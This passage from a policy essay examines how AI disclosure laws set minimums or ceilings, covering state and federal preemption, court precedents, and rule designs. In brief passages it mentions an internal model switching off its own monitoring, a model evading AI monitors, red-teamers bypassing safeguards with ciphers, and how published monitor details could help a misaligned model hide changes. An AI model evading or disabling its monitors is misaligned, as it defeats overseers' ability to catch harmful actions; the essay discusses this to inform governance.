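The argument that legal protection encourages companies to participate is weak for this bill. OpenAI and its main competitors already had to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports under SB 53, so Illinois would have given up its residents' right to sue in exchange for documents that were largely public. The argument would be stronger for a company that no disclosure law covers, or for a liability shield that required something difficult, such as letting outside evaluators publish their findings.

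The bill went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February and was still there in April. In July Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires annual outside audits. The Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported that law, so OpenAI was willing to accept something stricter than the shield it also supported.

### Drug labels and airbags

Federal law can block lawsuits that state law allows. The Supreme Court has decided several cases about whether a federal safety rule allows a stricter state one, and it has ruled both ways.

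Diana Levine lost an arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. A Vermont jury found that the label hadn't warned adequately about injecting the drug into a vein. Wyeth argued that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. Vermont's highest court held that the federal requirements set only a minimum, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for Levine, six to three, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

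The case is a close match for AI disclosure because a drug label is a disclosure document. The decision depended partly on whether Wyeth could have disclosed more. Federal rules let it strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's approval, so it could have obeyed both the FDA and the Vermont jury.

Makers of generic drugs can't strengthen their warnings on their own, because they must copy the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that patients couldn't sue them under state law for inadequate warnings. The same label could therefore be a minimum for the brand-name maker and a maximum for the generic maker. Like Wyeth, frontier developers may always disclose more than current state laws require.

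*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) reached the opposite result. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no driver's airbag, and argued that Honda should have fitted one. Federal rules for that model year required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of a manufacturer's cars. By five votes to four, the Court held that her claim conflicted with federal law. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices, phased in gradually, partly to lower costs and win public acceptance, and a state duty to fit airbags would have defeated that plan.

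The federal statute said that complying with a safety standard didn't exempt anyone from liability under common law. Geier still lost, because the majority held that this clause didn't protect claims that conflicted with the standard's purpose.

But offering companies a choice doesn't always have this effect. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court let a family sue over a lap-only seat belt even though federal rules allowed either that or a lap-and-shoulder belt. The Court found that keeping the choice open hadn't been an important aim of the rule.

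Suppose a federal agency lets developers monitor their internal models using either human reviewers or other AI systems. A developer chooses AI monitors, a model evades them, and a California jury finds that a careful company would have used human reviewers. The developer would cite *Geier* and argue that the agency wanted companies to try both methods. The victims would cite *Williamson* and argue that the agency allowed both without caring whether anyone used AI monitors. Much would depend on what the agency wrote when it issued the rule, so regulators who intend a minimum have good reason to state that the rule does not preempt stricter duties under state law.

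### The fight over state AI laws

Congress can write a preemption clause that largely settles in advance whether a legal minimum is also a maximum. It has spent much of 2026 arguing about how far such a clause should reach for AI.

The dispute began with much broader proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House argued states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

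In June, OpenAI proposed a different route, "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Companies would then face one set of rules, but the states would have written much of it.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined frontier safety duties much like California's with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy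 group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the states' floor "into a federal ceiling".

The bar might have reached well beyond those laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argued that courts would probably consider what a state law does rather than how it is labeled. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. A state law on how chatbots treat children might be struck down for the same reason if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Ordinary product liability law would survive, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, though after *Geier* a clause that protects such law in general doesn't protect every lawsuit.

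Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and enforce their general laws. But the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, so states would lose most of their power over disclosure. One supporter said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that the "narrower preemption" had helped win her over.

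The same bill would also limit the federal government by allowing only the Secretary of Commerce, through an emergency order, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would matter to developers because in June the Commerce Department used export controls that, by Bullock's account, forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Fable 5 model.

The Senate was meanwhile working on a potentially stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The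 negotiators, including Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, hadn't published a text. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they still disagreed about how far to go, and that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had made her concerns public.

A duty of care would make preemption less rigid, because the standard of reasonable care can rise when developers learn more, just as it did for tugboats after radios became cheap. But if preemption removed state laws and only the Commerce Secretary could enforce the duty, its strictness would depend heavily on who held that office.

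On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress earlier that month, Trahan released an outline that changes the FRONTIER Act's clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text still hadn't been released.

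Suppose Congress passed one of these proposals, and California then passed a law in 2027 requiring developers to answer all fifteen questions on internal deployment. The effect on California's law would depend heavily on which proposal Congress had passed.

| Proposal | Likely effect on the California law |
|---|---|
| House draft, June | Bars it for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Bars it as a new transparency duty |
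| Senate draft, September | Probably overrides it, depending on the final text |
| FRONTIER Act outline, November | Lets it stand if it is more protective than the federal law |

None of the four had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

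### One rulebook or a federal floor

The first argument for a single rulebook is cost. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, not disclosure laws specifically.

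Very few of those laws concern what frontier developers disclose, and the ones that do are similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's and New York's. A developer can prepare one framework for all three states, meet the shortest reporting deadline and add the audit Illinois requires. Complying would get harder if twenty states each wrote their own list of requirements, but for now duplication is a weak reason to stop states from asking for more disclosure.

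A better argument is that the federal government could set a higher minimum than any state can. Bullock makes this argument, though he opposed the June draft as written. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of frameworks and system cards. The FRONTIER Act also calls for rules on minimum requirements. Its penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day lapse could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

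Bullock also doubts that Illinois can make its audits work without federal help. Developers choose and pay their auditors, who will be tempted to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest, while Illinois has only the general wording of its statute to rely on.

These are reasons for a strong federal law, but they don't require Congress to bar stricter state laws. A federal agency can license auditors under a floor as well as under a ceiling. The stronger link between federal safety duties and preemption is political. Obernolte had long wanted preemption, and Bullock describes the June draft as a trade in which Obernolte accepted real safety duties and Trahan accepted broad preemption. If Republicans won't vote for a floor, the choice may be between a federal ceiling and no federal law. President Trump would also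 have to sign the bill, whether it set a floor or a ceiling.

The main argument against a ceiling is that it would fix the rules at what Congress could agree on in 2026. Bullock expects states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible earlier, as the risks become harder to deny. Since the state laws passed so far are modest, a ceiling at their level would be low. The three-year limit in the June draft would help only if Congress let the ceiling expire, and three years is a long time in AI. Bullock thinks a fair compromise would preempt state laws only on the exact subjects where Congress replaces them with something robust.

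A ceiling might even encourage developers to volunteer more, if they no longer feared that a state would make their practices mandatory for everyone. But states couldn't respond when developers didn't volunteer more. The three state laws gave Congress a text to copy, and a ceiling would prevent states from trying out new requirements that Congress could copy later.

A floor has drawbacks too. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were three days and one state's were one day, a company would have to keep track of both. Lawyers would also argue over which rules are "more protective". For example, a state might require a longer report but accept it later, or replace public disclosure with a confidential filing that contains more. Trahan's outline leaves the details of that comparison to a bill she hadn't yet published.

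California and Illinois both limit what their cities can regulate. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves all AI regulation to the state. So Los Angeles can't require answers to the fifteen questions even if California never does. Both states accept the argument for one rulebook within their borders, where many local rules might be burdensome and few cities have the staff to enforce them. California has a better claim to its own rules than Los Angeles does, because it has already passed a law, has an office to receive the reports and is home to most of the companies.

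## Which designs keep a minimum from becoming the maximum?

A legislature that leaves room for stricter rules still has to set its own minimum, and some minimums give companies more reason to exceed them than others do. In the four-developer model, the leaders stopped at four answers because a fifth would have hurt them more than it helped. A drafter can make omissions riskier, raise the minimum over time, reward companies for answering more than it requires, or make extra answers safer to give. Regulators have tried versions of all four, mostly outside AI.

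### A duty to disclose whatever else matters

The directors of a British company may approve its annual accounts only if they are satisfied that the accounts give "a true and fair view" of its finances. Part 15 of the Companies Act 2006, *Accounts and reports* (2024), puts this duty above the detailed rules. If following every rule wouldn't give that view, the company must add the missing information. If, in special circumstances, following a rule would prevent a true and fair view, the directors must depart from the rule and explain in a note what they did, why, and what effect it had.

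The Financial Reporting Council, a regulator, told companies in *True and Fair* (2011) to make appropriate disclosures even where accounting standards don't require them, and not to use detailed rules as an excuse for poor accounting. It also asked directors and auditors to stand back before finishing and consider whether the accounts as a whole give a fair picture. A developer could review a system card the same way. Its staff might answer all fifteen questions on internal deployment accurately and then realise that readers would think the monitoring works well, even though last month's tests suggested otherwise.

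American listed companies have a narrower duty than the British one, which covers the whole picture. The SEC's Rule 12b-20 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) requires them to add only the further material information needed to keep their required statements from being misleading.

The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Carl J. Simon* (1969), a criminal case, is the best-known test of whether following detailed rules is enough. Continental Vending Machine Corporation had lent $3.5 million to an affiliate, Valley, which had lent about the same amount to Harold Roth, Continental's president. Roth couldn't repay it. He and his family put up securities as collateral, but about 80% of them were Continental's own shares and debentures, which would lose their value just when Continental needed the money.

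A note to Continental's accounts said that "certain marketable securities" secured the debt and were worth more than the net amount owed. It didn't mention Roth's borrowing or identify the securities. The government padlocked Continental's plant a week after the company mailed the accounts.

Prosecutors charged three of the auditors. Eight leading accountants testified that professional standards didn't require the auditors to disclose Roth's borrowing or the make-up of the collateral. The judge told the jury that following the standards could be very persuasive evidence of good faith but wasn't necessarily conclusive, and the jury convicted all three. The appeals court upheld the convictions. It reasoned that accounting principles cover the usual case, where there is no reason to doubt the company's honesty, but these auditors knew the president was diverting the company's money.

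Suppose an AI developer's staff knew that an internal model had switched off its own monitoring, but the disclosure standard had no question about incidents. Under a duty like the one in *Simon*, the developer could not use that gap to justify leaving the incident out of its disclosure.

The case has limits, though. Prosecutors had to prove that the auditors knew the accounts were false and meant to mislead. The court also stressed that the expert witnesses hadn't pointed to any specific rule that settled the matter. A company that can point to such a rule has a better defence, so a long, detailed list of specific rules may weaken the general duty that comes with it.

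The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) exposed a bigger gap. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41%. An investor sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the trend.

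The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a "pure omission", where a company says nothing on a subject. They can still sue over a half-truth, where the company says something but leaves out a fact that changes its meaning. The SEC can also still punish a company for omitting what its rules require. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach* points out that the Court didn't explain when a half-truth becomes misleading.

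A developer that publishes half of its stress-test results runs a greater risk of being sued by investors than one that publishes none, which gives companies a reason to stay quiet. An AI law with a residual duty would therefore need to state that silence can breach that duty, and give someone the power to enforce it.

#### Does a broad duty change behaviour?

In two experiments reported in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis found that chief financial officers were less likely to report aggressively under a less precise standard than under a more precise one. The officers also agreed with each other more under the less precise standard, which is surprising because people often object that vague standards produce inconsistent answers. But *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* notes that the earlier research had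 tested only people with short-term incentives.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021), a theoretical paper, suggests when a broad duty will fail. It compares a rule that sets one benchmark for every project with a principle that adapts the benchmark to the project. The principle gives investors more relevant information, but it costs more to enforce because the enforcer has to understand each project. If penalties are low, the principle can't work at all. If they are somewhat higher, fixed rules may still be better because they deter more. The principle is better only when penalties are high, and very high penalties can backfire if investigators sometimes punish companies that complied.

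SB 53's maximum penalty looks low by this reasoning. If California added a residual duty and changed nothing else, a large developer might reasonably decide to risk the penalty rather than comply. The state would also need staff who could recognise what a system card had left out.

Companies can also abuse the freedom to depart from detailed rules. Livne and McNichols (2009), in *An Empirical Investigation of the True and Fair Override*, studied British companies that had used it. The departures for which companies gave figures significantly raised reported income and equity. Companies that made the most costly departures had less informative accounts than similar companies, though those that made less costly ones did not. An AI standard could avoid most of this problem by adopting only the British law's requirement to add information, and never letting a developer leave out a listed item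 because it thought the item misleading.

The Financial Reporting Council says departures should be extremely rare. Garvey, Parte and colleagues (2021) ask in *True and Fair Override* whether the rule is a working principle or lip service to something companies seldom apply. The duty can still be useful when departures are rare, since companies can usually give a fair view by adding a disclosure. But the rarity makes the duty's effect hard to measure, because nobody counts the sentences directors add to be safe.

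British law also exempts the smallest companies from the duty. It presumes that their minimum accounting items give a true and fair view, so the law can demand only the minimum from them. That may be sensible for a corner shop, but an AI law with a similar exemption would need to keep small companies with very capable models from qualifying for it.

### A standard that rises by rule

Japan has raised its efficiency standards for appliances and vehicles since the late 1990s through a programme called Top Runner. The country's energy conservation centre explains that officials base each new target on the most efficient products on the market, plus an allowance for expected progress (ECCJ, 2019). Manufacturers then have three to ten years to reach the target, according to a presentation to APEC, a forum of Pacific economies.

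If the best refrigerator on sale uses 300 kilowatt-hours a year and officials expect a 10% improvement, the target becomes 270. The IEA's *Top Runner Programme* describes how a manufacturer has to meet the target on average across everything it sells in the category. It could pass by selling equal numbers of a model that uses 240 and one that uses 300. Less efficient models can stay on the market, but the company has to offset them with more efficient ones.

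The Top Runner program's early results were good. ECCJ's *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006) compares the improvement officials forecast with what manufacturers achieved over about six years.

| Product | Forecast improvement in efficiency | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 30.5% | 55.2% |

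Products in thirteen groups improved by 48%, compared with an expected 35%, according to bigEE, a website on energy efficiency in buildings. Manufacturers therefore went past the target, whereas most American refrigerator makers clustered at the Energy Star line.

The comparison is less impressive if the forecasts were too cautious, as the one for refrigerators probably was. Nobody knows how much Japanese products would have improved without the programme. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* (2006) adds that the government calculated energy savings by assuming the average size and performance of products wouldn't change. If families bought bigger televisions, the country saved less electricity than the government calculated.

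Manufacturers also found a way to lower their own targets. Under Japan's fuel-economy standards, the requirement drops in steps as a car's weight rises. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that cars got heavier in response. In an earlier draft, they estimated that 10% of vehicles clustered at the weights where the requirement fell. They put the harm from the extra weight at about $1,500 for each affected car, or $700 million a year.

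A company that expects its best product to become everyone's next target might hold that product back. Top Runner seems to have avoided the worst of this, perhaps because the leader is already closest to the new target. In Puller's model, a leader gains from a stricter standard when its rivals have further to go to meet it.

The European Union had to revise its energy labels because the requirements for each grade didn't rise as products improved. The labels originally graded appliances from A to G, and officials added A+, A++ and A+++ at the top. EU rules meanwhile took most refrigerators below A+ off the market, so buyers might not realise that an A+ refrigerator was among the worst on sale.

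In 2021 the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for energy labels on several products, with requirements so high that it expected the top class to be empty at first. The 2017 regulation behind the change also requires another rescaling if further progress is likely and either 30% of the units sold reach A or half reach A or B. The empty class gives manufacturers something to aim for beyond the legal minimum. Rescaling causes some confusion, because a refrigerator can drop several grades overnight without using any more electricity.

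#### Rising standards in AI

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a standard meant to rise by itself. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and METR quotes the Code's definition of the term: "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". California's SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they incorporate industry consensus on best practice. If one company develops a better way to test its monitors, the Code's standard should rise at once, while California's should rise only after most of the industry has adopted the method.

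Unlike a Japanese manufacturer, which can look up its target as a number, an AI developer has no figure for the state of the art. Someone at the EU's AI Office has to decide what the state of the art is and tell a company that it has fallen behind. OpenAI still describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" in its compliance document, which could mean either that the company falls short of the state of the art or that the state of the art isn't very advanced.

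The target in the Code's clause also can't rise if the leading company stops improving, and it would fall for everyone if that company cut back. Top Runner's allowance for expected progress partly solves this problem, because it lets officials set a target that no company has reached yet.

SB 53 requires two yearly reviews, but neither necessarily raises the minimum. Large developers must review their own frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. California's Department of Technology must also advise the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This second review covers who must disclose, but it doesn't require anyone to reconsider the ten framework topics or the contents of a transparency report, and the legislature can ignore the advice.

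That may be less of a weakness than it looks. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules, and they expect California to strengthen its approach. To make this more likely, a legislature could have the disclosure requirements expire on a set date unless it renews or replaces them, though the minimum might disappear if it did neither.

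The schedule would have to be much shorter than in Japan, where officials chose target years that left room for at least two changes of model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so two changes would take roughly seven months. Few regulators could investigate current practice, consult companies and publish a new target in that time.

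### Credit above the pass line

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is a standard that more than fifty countries use to publish information about their oil, gas and mining industries. It divides disclosures into three tiers. Countries must make the "required" ones. A national group of officials, companies and campaigners must consider each "expected" disclosure and record the reasons if the country doesn't make it, much as British companies "comply or explain". The "encouraged" disclosures are optional.

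Under the system introduced in 2021, the EITI's assessors also give a country 90 points for fully meeting a requirement and 100 for exceeding it. A country that fully meets every requirement but exceeds none therefore scores about 90, which is rated "high", while a "very high" rating starts at 93. In the four-developer model, this kind of credit was enough to get developer A to exceed the minimum.

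Some disclosures have moved up the tiers. The EITI first recommended that countries reveal who ultimately owns extractive companies, then required it from 2020. It also encouraged countries to publish their contracts with these companies, then required this for new contracts from 2021. The lower tiers let willing countries show that disclosure was possible. But campaigners were pressing for both changes anyway, so we can't tell how much the tiers contributed.

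Tiers can also make it easier to put off a difficult requirement. A drafter who faces opposition to a question about failed safeguards can move it to the "encouraged" list, where most developers can say they support it without having to answer it. The "expected" tier is more useful for such questions because a developer that doesn't answer has to give a reason, which readers can judge.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading each framework from A (meant as the gold standard) to F (substandard) on seven criteria, including how credible it is and how much outside scrutiny it allows. Because the rubric has no pass mark, a company with a C can't say that it has passed and has nothing more to do.

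SaferAI's scores work similarly, and leave even the best companies plenty of room to improve. Yet xAI's and Google DeepMind's scores fell when they revised their frameworks. A grade affects a company only if people who matter to the company read it. Government purchasers could help by giving extra weight to bids from higher-graded developers, which would give a higher grade some financial value.

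Grading takes a lot of expert work, and experts can disagree about whether a framework is credible. Companies can also write for the grader. A developer that knows a rubric gives points for annual audits can promise them in one sentence, and the grader has to decide how much credit to give that promise before any audit has taken place. A graded rubric is still a list, so it doesn't cover risks its writers didn't think of.

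### Commitments kept apart from aims

SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise little. They would be more willing to publish demanding goals if missing a goal didn't count as breaking a promise.

Anthropic adopted this approach in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy distinguishes what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as firm commitments, but promised to report its progress publicly. The company also publishes risk reports, and Charnock and colleagues note that these will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models.

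Anthropic argued that one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards in its old policy without help from governments or the rest of the industry. It could have technically kept its promises by defining those safeguards loosely, but it said this would have defeated their purpose. If Holden Karnofsky is right about the pressure the old commitments created, a firm promise can make a company's risk assessments less honest, and a goal the company can admit to missing may be better for disclosure.

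Critics objected to the removal of the promise to pause development. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that he liked the emphasis on transparency. But he worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

Both sides have a point, because Anthropic added new public aims while weakening an existing commitment. The critics' objection applies much less to a developer that keeps every existing commitment and also publishes a list of harder goals.

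It is too early to know whether the split works. The most useful evidence would be a progress report in which Anthropic admits missing an important goal and explains why. If every report shows that the company met its goals, it may be setting easy ones, and if it quietly drops the ones it misses, the roadmap is mostly publicity.

Readers may also mistake aims for commitments. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic "has committed to" central logs that reveal security threats and worrying behaviour, citing the roadmap. If specialists make this mistake, journalists and customers will too, and a company could get credit for promises it hasn't made. Printing "we may not achieve this" beside each goal would help.

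### Examiners who can ask anything

A written question can cover only problems that somebody thought of in advance, but an examiner inside a company, like INPO's inspectors at nuclear plants, can notice something odd and ask about it.

Outside testers have found weaknesses in AI developers' safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found ways past unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, including harmful requests disguised in ciphers. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. One of the fifteen questions on internal deployment is whether a developer has stress-tested its monitors, but no question could have covered a specific weakness that nobody had found yet.

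These cases come from companies that chose to let examiners in, and Charnock and colleagues mention them because they went well. We don't know how often examiners found nothing, or what they would have found at a less willing company.

Gomez and colleagues propose an internal version, in which the developer's own audit team would report directly to the board and choose what to examine based on where the risks are, instead of working through a fixed list. The team could audit the models, the security and monitoring around them, or governance, meaning the decisions of the people in charge. Model audits give the most direct information about dangerous capabilities, but their results go out of date fastest and they are the most likely to delay a release. Governance audits are cheaper and stay useful for longer.

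Internal auditors pose less of a security risk than external ones because fewer people outside the company see confidential information. But they are employees, so their independence is easier to doubt. With either kind, the public may learn nothing unless someone publishes the findings, so audits can raise safety standards without increasing disclosure.

Outside examiners can also lose their independence. Bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest American banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised these banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. An AI evaluator that depends on developers for access, and perhaps for its next contract, could develop the same habits.

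A law could reduce these problems by giving examiners a right to enter and ask questions, having someone other than the developer choose and pay them, and moving them between companies every few years. Finding enough people with the right skills would still be difficult, because most of them work for the developers.

### Protection for saying more

A developer that answers more questions than it has to gives regulators, rivals and future plaintiffs more material to use against it. A legislature can reduce that risk without creating a safe harbour by limiting how others may use what the developer volunteers, as Congress did for disclosures about the year-2000 bug.

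Since the 1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares what it learns. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally won't impose a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports, many of them about events that inspectors wouldn't have known to ask about.

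The number of reports shows that people use the system, but it doesn't measure how much safer flying has become as a result. The system protects individuals, who may fear losing their licences, but a large company may be harder to reassure.

Corporate disclosure provides closer evidence. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue companies over forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied high-technology companies, which had faced many such lawsuits, and found that these companies published more forecasts afterwards. To get the protection, companies usually attach warnings about what could go wrong, and these warnings have often become standard paragraphs that few people read. A similar law for AI might lead developers to publish more stress-test results, each with standard warnings written by lawyers.

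Confidentiality is a simpler form of protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings private, which would make developers more open with them. They also mention a worry that pressure to publish could lead a company to examine its own practices less closely, to avoid finding problems it would then be pressed to disclose.

Both kinds of protection have drawbacks. A victim might lose the best evidence of what a company knew, and outsiders might never see a confidential report. A company could also put embarrassing facts into a protected document to keep them out of court. A drafter can limit this by protecting only information that no rule already requires, and only if the company provides it promptly and before an investigation starts.

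### Rewriting one question

One of Charnock and colleagues' four priority questions is what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods. Suppose a developer's staff and models made 1,000 changes last quarter and experts reviewed 950, so the developer answers, "Experts review 95% of changes, with help from an AI system."

The answer is accurate, but the developer also knows that all 50 unreviewed changes were to the code that scores the model's answers during training, where a small alteration could train the model to behave badly. It also knows that reviewers caught only 28 of the 40 flaws the security team planted as a test. Three of the designs would change the question and the answer in different ways.

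| Design | What the drafter adds to the question | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Residual duty | "Add anything else an outside expert needs to judge whether a harmful change could get through." | Where the 50 unreviewed changes were, and the 12 flaws that reviewers missed |
| Rising standard | "What share of planted flaws do your reviewers catch? Next year's target is this year's best result plus five percentage points." | Its 70% result, and an improvement to reach the target |
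| Credit above the line | Expected: the share of planted flaws caught, or a reason for not reporting it. Encouraged: what got through, and what the company changed as a result | The 70% result or a public reason for withholding it, and the rest if it wants a higher score |

Only the residual duty reveals where the unreviewed changes were, because nobody drafting the other two questions thought to ask. How much the developer must disclose under that duty depends on its wording. Under a rule like the SEC's, the developer would probably have to disclose the 50 changes, since "95%" suggests that the rest were unimportant, but it could argue that the planted flaws are a separate subject. That argument would be much weaker under a rule like the British one.

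A residual duty also covers only what the developer knows. If the security team had never planted any flaws, there would be no result to disclose, and the developer might decide not to run the test next year. The rising standard avoids this by requiring every developer to run the test. If the best company caught 80% this year, the target would be 85%, and this developer's reviewers would have to catch 34 flaws out of 40 instead of 28.

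The drafter has a good reason to base the target on flaws caught rather than changes reviewed, because the developer could raise its share of changes reviewed without anybody reading another line of code. If it split 500 of its reviewed changes into four parts each, it would have 2,500 changes and 2,450 reviews, and its share would rise from 95% to 98%. Japanese carmakers did something similar when they added weight. Developers could also cheat on a target for flaws caught by planting obvious flaws, so an outsider would have to choose which flaws to plant.

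With tiered credit, the developer gets the same points for reporting 70% as for reporting 95%. This is deliberate, because a company with a poor result would otherwise have a reason to hide it. But the developer can also withhold the result as commercially sensitive and accept a lower score, so this version depends most on readers noticing the gap and asking about it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a later version of the question could track the defects that reviewers find. They also warn that such figures could expose gaps in oversight and may belong in private reports to regulators. For example, publishing the location of the 50 unreviewed changes would show an attacker, or a misaligned model, where to hide a harmful change. The developer could send that detail to the state and publish only the 70% figure.

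## Are there good reasons to stop at the minimum?

A developer makes its models less safe if it publishes where its unreviewed code changes are. Companies have other respectable reasons for stopping at a short list, and some are good enough that a drafter should leave certain questions off the list.

### Disclosures that do harm

Developers have the clearest reason to stop at the minimum when saying more would reveal details of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch a user or a model that misbehaves anyway. A company can explain how it trains a model to be honest without helping an attacker much. But if it publishes how its monitor flags suspicious commands, an attacker can write commands that avoid detection, and a misaligned model that has read the description could do the same.

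People in computer security have dealt with this problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and publishes only after the company has had time to fix it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that AI needs a written process of this kind, and that the terms of service of many AI tools still discourage people from looking for flaws. A developer could immediately publish that its monitor caught 70% of test attacks, tell a regulator which attacks got through, and publish those once they no longer work. But some weaknesses in AI monitors may have no fix for years, and their details would have to stay private.

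Figures on computing and research speed are harder to disclose, because competitors can use them as soon as they are published. In November 2026 Anthropic withheld a lot of information for this reason. METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they examined performance data, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

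According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a serious reason, because if the evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research the most, competitors will copy them, and everyone will have less time to make the resulting models safe. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more. The redactions also did little to reduce the other danger, that companies hurry because they think a rival is pulling ahead. METR published the headline figure, and rivals can feel they have to catch up without knowing how Anthropic achieved it.

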